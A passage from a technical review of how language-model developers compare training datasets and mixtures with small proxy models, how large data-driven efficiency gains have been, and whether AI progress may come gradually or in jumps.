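where $g$ measures how well the update from the training data agrees with the direction that would improve the validation loss, and $h$ measures the cost of overshooting. Suppose dataset A has $g = 10$ and $h = 8$, and dataset B has $g = 9$ and $h = 4$ (in arbitrary units). At a learning rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.96 and B by 0.88. At a learning rate of 1, A lowers it by 6 and B by 7. The ranking changes at 0.5, although the data is the same.

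With a very small learning rate, the second term almost disappears. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models perform poorly, but the developer only needs to rank them. To test this, they compared 23 datasets in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the larger models separately for each dataset.

For three different proxy models, the rank correlation (1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated) was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 with small ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs of datasets are in the right order, close to the 80% in *DataDecide*, and 0.92 means about 88%. With standard rates, choosing one of the proxy's top few datasets could also lead to a validation loss more than 0.25 higher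 than with the best dataset, which is a very large difference.

The test may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Ten of the 23 datasets were variations on The Pile, and the main measure was loss on held-out text from The Pile. The loss of a proxy trained with a tiny learning rate mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text, which should make those ten unusually easy to rank. The method also improved the rankings on nearly all the other measures, including benchmarks. However, the largest models had 1 billion parameters, and the proof that the method works applies only to a much simpler kind of model.

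Wang and colleagues also exclude curricula and repeated data. A tiny learning rate would be a poor way to test whether good data should come last in training, because the answer depends on how the learning rate decays.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also blame tuning for many failed predictions, but they propose tuning small models much more thoroughly. When they tried random combinations of settings, only 7.9% came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four combinations per size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. These extra small runs take relatively little compute, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. But they recommend the approach for comparing model designs on fixed data, and say that choosing data probably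 needs different techniques.

### Searching for the best mixture

Choosing a mixing ratio is harder than choosing between finished datasets, because there are infinitely many candidates. *DoReMi* (2023) reduced the search to two small training runs. The first trains a reference model. The second trains a proxy that repeatedly raises the share of any source on which its loss is still above the reference model's:

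$$p_j \;\leftarrow\; \frac{1}{Z}\; p_j \exp\!\left(\eta \max\{L_j - L_{\text{ref},j},\, 0\}\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of source $j$, $\eta$ is the step size and $Z$ makes the shares add up to 1. The update uses the same subtraction as RHO-LOSS, but applies it to whole sources instead of single examples. If three sources start with equal shares and the proxy's loss on them exceeds the reference loss by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, one update with $\eta = 1$ changes their shares to 44%, 29% and 27%. The full-size model then trains on the average shares from the proxy's run. DoReMi reports that this made training on The Pile 2.6 times faster and that the mixture worked for a model 30 times larger than the proxy.

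*RegMix* (2024) trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of 17 sources, then fitted a regression to the results to predict how a mixture would perform. NVIDIA later refined this method to make ClimbMix.

In *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), these methods did not reliably beat taking equal amounts of text from every source, which needs no proxy runs. The researchers trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources, and every existing method did worse than equal shares on at least one of them. The largest deficit was 6.9 points of perplexity (the exponential of the loss).

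Simple formulas fitted the relation between shares and loss very well, so the problem was the poor values that the methods chose for the constants. DoReMi, for example, assumes that training on one source improves the model only on that source, although text from a question-and-answer site about programming presumably also helps with code. The Aioli method estimates these effects during training and beat equal shares on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 points on average.

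Equal shares were a strong baseline partly because the test's score gave every source equal weight. A developer who cares about particular skills may have more to gain from searching for a better mixture. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, mixed 64 sources to train 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The best mixture improved the average result on 52 tasks by 12% over a baseline that sampled each source in proportion to its size, and it reached that baseline's final performance in about a third of the training steps.

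By the study's own rule, a search over 64 sources takes about 195 proxy runs, which together use roughly 18% as much compute as one full run. If only one model of that size used the mixture, the threefold saving would therefore shrink to about twofold. The researchers also evaluated the mixture on the tasks they had used to choose it, and did not compare it with equal shares in that experiment. The result therefore shows that mixing can produce a large gain on chosen tasks, but it doesn't overturn the Aioli result.

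*Olmix* also tested how small a proxy can be. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as the 1-billion-parameter model did, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. RegMix's success with proxies described as having 1 million parameters is consistent with this, because the *Olmix* researchers found in its code that those models had closer to 15 million.

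The mixture with the best predicted score did worse in practice than one chosen with a penalty for moving away from the sources' natural proportions. An optimiser tends to find mixtures whose predicted scores are too good, so a search usually gains somewhat less than predicted.

Other recent work is more favourable to proxy methods. *FastMix* (2026) describes RegMix and CLIMB as generally stronger and more stable than methods that adjust the mixture during training. *RegMix-D* (2026), by contrast, reports better results than RegMix from a mixture that changes during training, using a quarter as many proxies. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), tiny proxies become inaccurate when the goal includes difficult mathematics and code. All of these papers propose their own methods, so none is a neutral assessment.

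### Predicting the size of the gain

A developer can rank datasets correctly and still not know whether a new one helps as much as 1.2 times the compute or 3 times. Estimating the gain requires extrapolation, and small errors grow the further the developer extrapolates. The table shows two invented scaling laws with different floors (the loss that no amount of compute can remove).

| Compute | $1.5 + 2.0\,C^{-0.10}$ | $2.0 + 1.5\,C^{-0.147}$ |
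|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

These laws differ by 0.2 at a compute budget of a million, but experiments with budgets between 1 and 100 could hardly distinguish them. Lourie and colleagues observed this problem when they fitted the same model repeatedly, each time using 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each gave a different estimate of the floor.

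The next step, predicting benchmark scores from loss, is often less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly. The pattern for a task could also depend on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean curve in another's.

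Comparing datasets is harder still, because the choice of held-out text for measuring loss can change which dataset looks better. Among models with the same loss on C4 text, those trained on the RedPajama corpus looked better on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, than those trained on C4. The order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead.

The 39% figure describes one set of models and tasks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better techniques may overcome the problem. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports some success. They kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed and predicted accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. A simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy fitted several popular benchmarks, for models with up to 17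 billion parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve, and reduced the average prediction error on 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%.

These replies show that scores are more predictable than the 39% suggests, at least when the data stays the same. Krajewski and colleagues used only two data mixtures, which is too few to show that their method can choose between datasets. Their average error of about 2 points is also large compared with most gains from data. SigLIP needed ten times as much data to gain 3 points on ImageNet, and at that rate an error of 2 points corresponds to a more than fourfold difference in the amount of data. The errors for two similar datasets may partly cancel, but none of these studies measured how much.

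Lourie and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper why the effect of changing the data is especially hard to forecast. Models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ, so a developer can compare designs by loss alone. When the data changes, loss is no longer enough, and the developer has to predict benchmark scores directly.

### Gains that appear or disappear with scale

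A small experiment can also give a result that is correct for the small model but doesn't hold for a larger one. For example, below a critical mixing ratio, a small model learns nothing from a source that a larger model would benefit from. Running more seeds would only make the developer more confident that the source is useless.

The best mixture can also shift gradually as models grow. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that the best share of knowledge-rich text rose with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fell. Some methods account for this by including model size in the regression, which requires proxy runs at several sizes.

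It is unclear how common such reversals are. Magnusson and colleagues' 80% figure suggests that few datasets change places between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, but the curves they plotted crossed often, and they could not easily distinguish real crossings from noise. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which an unfiltered pool of web text overtook text from DCLM's strict filter once the models were large enough and had trained for long enough. A shortage of filtered text probably doesn't explain the result. The filter had kept only about 2% of the pool, but the unfiltered pool still did better when the researchers used 100 million tokens of filtered text, several times more than the filter had kept.

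*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) looked for a similar effect by varying the share of documents that a quality filter kept, at several model sizes and lengths of training. After allowing for noise, the researchers found no clear trend in the best share as compute grew. They suggest that another group reported a trend because it relied on extrapolation. A developer who expects a reversal can train proxies at several sizes and check whether the advantage is shrinking. However, noise makes the two datasets hardest to tell apart near the crossing point, where they perform almost equally.

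## How much these gains add up to, and whether more will come

Researchers can't easily forecast how much one new dataset will help, but they can measure afterwards how much training data has improved over several years. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that did this for 2019 to 2025. On fairly easy benchmarks, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, compared with 3.7 times for six years of published improvements to models. Gundlach and colleagues, who studied 2012 to 2023, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They attribute most of the progress they can explain to two changes in how people design and size models, and think better data contributed a factor of 3 at most.

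### Seven model recipes and seven corpora

For each year, Patel and Han chose one public corpus and one open model recipe, which covers the architecture, the parameters' starting values, the rule for updating them and the learning-rate schedule. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's and the 2025 recipe was OLMo 2's. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from the whole web.

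They trained models at five compute budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and looked for the best model size for each combination at each budget. To calculate a multiplier, they took the average score the older corpus reached at a given budget, found the smallest budget at which the newer one matched it, and divided the first budget by the second. For example, if reaching a score takes $10^{19}$ FLOP with the 2019 data and $8.3 \times 10^{17}$ with the 2025 data, the multiplier is 12.

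Measured in compute, the gains over six years were 12.0 times from data (1.51 times a year) and 3.7 times from recipes (1.24 times a year). Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent, because adding one effect for each recipe and one for each corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. The compute gains overlap a lot, however. If they multiplied fully, changing both together would give a gain of 44 times, but the actual gain was only about 15 times (1.57 times a year). The effects on scores can add up even when the compute gains don't multiply, because scores don't rise evenly each time compute doubles.

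Newer data was not always better. The Pile came out after OpenWebText and is far larger, but it scored well below it. For variety, its makers combined 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so much of this text probably did little for the score. Patel and Han also had to extrapolate the Pile's multiplier. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, where OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens would soon run out.

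The largest runs used about a third of the compute of nanochat's two-hour record, and Patel and Han doubt that the 12-fold gain would hold for much larger models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. A large model may have room for mediocre text as well, and strict filtering would leave so little text that training would have to repeat the same pages dozens of times. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText would not have needed repeating. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of repetition, which is the main drawback of strict filtering.

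It probably also undervalues the recipes, because much research on models has aimed to make larger runs possible by keeping training stable or reducing memory use. That work does little to raise the score of a model small enough to train without it.

### Why the estimates of data's share differ so much

Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier statistical estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. By combining their own experiments with estimates from other papers, they could account for a factor of 3,360:

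- Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer contributed a factor of 352.
- Changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data contributed 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of data should grow just as fast.
- Everything else they counted contributed about 2.6.

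The first two items make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both gains grow with compute, so they are much larger in frontier models than in small ones. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it could come from data selection, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their extrapolation.

Patel and Han's experiment excludes both of the large gains, which came from the Transformer and from later advice about dividing compute. Every recipe since 2019 uses a Transformer, and Patel and Han searched for the best model size each time, so even the 2019 recipe benefited from the later advice. The table shows how much these exclusions matter. Data's share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the combined multiplier, and the first three rows use Gundlach and colleagues' upper limit of 3 for data.

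| Comparison | Gain from everything except data | Gain from data | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, all items | 3,360 | 3 | 12% |
| Without the switch to Transformers | 9.5 | 3 | 33% |
| Also without the new division of compute | 2.6 | 3 | 54% |
| Patel and Han | 3.7 | 12.0 | 66% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of starting point. The gains since the LSTM come mostly from the Transformer, but if the comparison starts with GPT-2, data matters at least as much as the rest. The factor of 352 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to runs of about $10^{22}$ FLOP.

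The remaining difference, between 3 and 12, is also smaller than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues based their limit on the DataComp-LM project, in which most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. But they note that the project's organisers claimed a tenfold gain for their own best corpus.

The share of the gains credited to data also depends on the measure. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used loss, while Patel and Han used benchmark scores. For example, a new architecture might lower the loss on all text as much as doubling the compute would, with test scores rising to match. A new corpus of school-like pages might then raise test scores as much as ten times the compute would, but leave the loss on ordinary web text unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, data would account for 77% of the combined gain in test scores but none of the reduction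 in loss.

Patel and Han saw a small example of this conflict. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the NeoX recipe scored lower than the GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks but had a lower loss on held-out educational text. They suspect noise in the benchmarks. A 12-fold gain on ten easy tests is still good evidence that data has improved, but testing programming or general text prediction could give a very different number.

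### Does better data explain progress at the frontier?

Beren Millidge had proposed an experiment much like Patel and Han's in 2025, and had bet that most of the gain would come from the datasets. His main example compared Llama 2 (2023) with Qwen3 (2025). He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Qwen3's training data is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test, with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He suspects that Llama 2 would still be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, an ability that nobody measures.

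Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence, and his example doesn't separate the effect of better data from the effect of more data. But companies do appear to find data valuable. He estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell expert-written and labelled examples, each have revenue of about $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers.

Anson Ho guessed in Epoch AI's newsletter that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% confidence range of 2 to 50 times. He finds the central figure strange because it would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have broadly similar designs. He thinks better data and innovations whose benefit grows with compute each explain part of this gain, but he isn't convinced that together they explain all of it. Models also kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training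 compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily than those innovations do.

His best argument for data is that developers now train models on text written by other models. As with DistilBERT, the saving is smaller if you count the older model's compute. Some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress, so the practice can't be the whole explanation.

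In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes uses nanochat to check these estimates. Matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with an early-2026 version of nanochat, about 600 times less. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these rough numbers to multiply to 600, but the 8 is reasonably close to Patel and Han's 12. Both figures describe small models, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

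### Many small gains and a few large ones

Amodei says that gains of 1.2x are frequent, gains of 2x occasional and gains of 10x rare, but this doesn't show which size contributes most overall. It takes about 13 gains of 1.2x to equal one gain of 10x. A company that finds 30 gains of 1.2x for every gain of 10x therefore gets most of its progress from the small ones, if they combine without much overlap.

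Amodei's examples also include changes to the architecture and more efficient use of hardware, and he guesses that all such improvements, including those to data, are together worth a factor of about 4 each year. Byrnes suspects that some of this counts the same progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of the theoretical speed of its chips, buys many more, and finds that the larger cluster reaches only 40%. Its engineers get it back to 60% and record a multiplier of 1.5. An outsider would say that the company bought more compute and used it as efficiently as before. Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and may have misunderstood Amodei, but the example shows why the multipliers recorded inside a company may not match its measured progress.

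Public evidence suggests that a very few innovations account for most of the gains from model design. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain comes from innovations that need a lot of compute to be useful, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives. On a small model, three improvements that work at any scale had the same combined effect as using 3.5 times the compute.

Karpathy's automated tuning of nanochat in March 2026 shows the opposite pattern. The 20 or so useful changes from its 700 experiments made training 1.12 times faster in total. The final model also scored somewhat higher, so the true gain was larger. If all 20 changes contributed equally to the speed-up, each made training about 0.6% faster. At that rate, matching the 1.37-fold speed-up in the run that switched nanochat's dataset would take about 55 such changes.

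A single change of 0.6% would be too small to distinguish from the noise between training runs. A person would have little reason to spend a day on one, but the search may be worthwhile with a program that can test hundreds. If such changes never ran out, doubling nanochat's efficiency this way would take about 4,200 experiments.

### Reasons to expect more gains

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by Patel and Han, observed that many past improvements to training data look like ones an automated researcher could find by training small models on two versions of the data and keeping the better version. Such comparisons identify the better of two datasets about four times in five, which is accurate enough to discard most bad ideas. If automated researchers did this work, progress from data could speed up considerably, even if each gain were small.

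Ho adds that better data might help AI research get around a limit on training compute. If most progress comes from innovations that work only in ever larger training runs, automated researchers can't achieve much without more chips. Better data could make a model more capable without a larger run. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence that filtering helps less as compute grows, so a search using only small models could keep finding filters that are useless for frontier models.

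Whether such research would keep accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps to find the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write this as a condition on $A$, the efficiency of training. Progress accelerates with no growth in compute or staff if

$$\varepsilon_{\text{self}} + \varepsilon_{\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}} > 1$$

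The first term is the percentage by which the pace of improvement changes when $A$ is 1% higher, leaving aside help from AI. It is below 1 if good ideas become harder to find. The product is the extra help from AI, calculated as how much a 1% gain in efficiency raises the models' capability times how much that increase in capability speeds up research. With invented values of 0.6 for the first term and 0.25 for the product, the total is 0.85, so each gain contributes to the next but growth gradually slows. If the product rises to 0.5, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

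Using a general index of AI capability, they calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9%, though it seems to be rising. They also list high-quality data among the inputs that could limit progress. An automated researcher can test thousands of filters, but this helps less and less if the filters all select from the same pages.

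### Why the gains may become smaller

Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from Common Crawl. They describe this kind of selection as using up a finite stock, because a developer can discard the worst pages only once. FineWeb-Edu already leaves out 92% of FineWeb. A second filter just as strict would leave about 100 billion tokens, which a 15-trillion-token training run would have to repeat about 150 times. Even if those pages were excellent, that much repetition would probably make them less useful than a larger, more ordinary corpus.

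Gains also overlap when two changes correct the same weakness. A strict quality filter removes many of the pages that selection during training would have skipped, and a corpus that is already mostly educational text benefits less from a mixing ratio that favours education. The gains from two improvements to the same data seem even more likely to overlap than those from the recipes and corpora in Patel and Han's results, although their experiment didn't test this.

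Some large gains came from correcting mistakes, and each correction can only be made once. Converting web pages to text stripped out their formulas until someone wrote a program to keep them, and removing every duplicate had deleted good older pages. Developers presumably still make mistakes that nobody has noticed. But the obvious ones had the largest effects and were the easiest to find, so the 12-fold gain over the 2019 dataset of Reddit links is a poor guide to the next six years.

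Synthetic data, such as NVIDIA's rewritten web pages or phi-1's textbooks, could change this by adding to the stock of good text. Patel and Han did not test it, but they single out one question for future research, which is whether a developer with a small amount of excellent text should have a model write variations on it or train on the original several times. If variations work much better, good text may stop being scarce.

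Ho notes that when new text mostly passes on what a stronger model knows, it helps smaller models reach an existing level of ability with less compute but doesn't by itself take the best model beyond that level. Going further requires a new source of information. In mathematics and programming, a program can provide this by checking answers and keeping only the correct ones. In other subjects, developers pay experts to write examples or build practice environments. These can also bring large gains, but developers have to pay for each skill separately, whereas a better filter improves everything at once. Millidge concluded that the need for so much expert work was a reason to expect general AI somewhat later.

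### Sudden jumps in other technologies

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

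Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump of more than a century. Such jumps contributed 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat the 32% as an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a less selective estimate of 4 in 50 technologies, with the caveat that this may also be too high. Neither of AI Impacts' two AI trends, chess and image classification, had a jump of even ten years. The second included AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that many people regard as the start of modern AI, though the record before it covered only two years.

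By this measure, large compute multipliers are less dramatic than they sound, because AI improves so quickly anyway. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.51 times a year for data, a ten-year jump would require a new corpus worth about 60 times the compute. At Ho's rate of ten times a year for all software, the corpus would have to be worth 10 billion times the compute. The only estimate of a data gain near 60 times is Davidson and colleagues' "more than 67 times" for technical text, which applies only to mathematics benchmarks. Even Minerva's score on MATH was only about three years ahead of what the forecasters expected.

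AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* found that trends in narrow product features had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. Changes to training data seem to follow the same pattern. They can greatly raise a model's score on addition or competition mathematics, but they improve its average over many tests by much less.

One of the historical cases also resembles the thresholds for mixing ratios. Aeroplanes became faster from 1903 onwards, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane could fly far enough to cross it. That aeroplane was about four times faster than the best ocean liner. Years of steady gains in speed appeared in the record all at once because range had passed a critical value. Someone who had followed both speed and range could have predicted the jump.

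Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, after a new family of ceramics raised the highest temperature for superconductivity in 1987, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. If training data behaved the same way, a very large gain from a new kind of dataset would suggest more gains soon afterwards. AI Impacts describes the pattern as a quick observation that still needs checking.

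### The dispute over sudden progress in AI

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, have long disagreed about whether AI will become powerful gradually or suddenly. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year. He argues that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will exist first and have nearly as much effect. When people work hard to improve something useful, it usually improves gradually, and sudden changes mostly affect qualities that nobody was trying to improve.

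Yudkowsky replied in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that having almost all the parts of a technology doesn't guarantee almost all of its effect. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, added little to existing techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance. Chimpanzees have brains very similar to ours but have had far less effect on the world. He later cited EfficientZero, which reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). He thought this result, if true, refuted Christiano's view for a part of AI where companies had already made a serious effort.

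The data experiments support Yudkowsky on one point, that a small change to the training data can have a very large effect on what a model can do. This happened when the share of invented biographies passed its threshold. Someone who looked only at the training recipe would not have expected such a difference.

But the largest effects appeared on problems few people had worked on, as Christiano would predict. Researchers had tried very few models on MATH before Minerva, and nobody was competing to teach addition to tiny transformers. Many teams had spent years trying to build a better general web corpus. On goals like that, new datasets brought gains of perhaps 1.3 to 3 times, and several groups reached similar results within a year or two.

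The dispute is about whether the most consequential abilities will improve steadily or abruptly. An ability such as doing AI research without supervision could depend on many skills that improve at different times, in which case it should improve fairly smoothly overall. It could also depend on one or two skills that are still missing, in which case a new dataset that supplied them would have an effect far out of proportion to its size. AI companies are now working directly on automating research, which favours Christiano's expectation of steady improvement. Yudkowsky would answer that effort smooths progress only on measurable scores, and that a system may still become useful abruptly once it no longer needs help with the last step.
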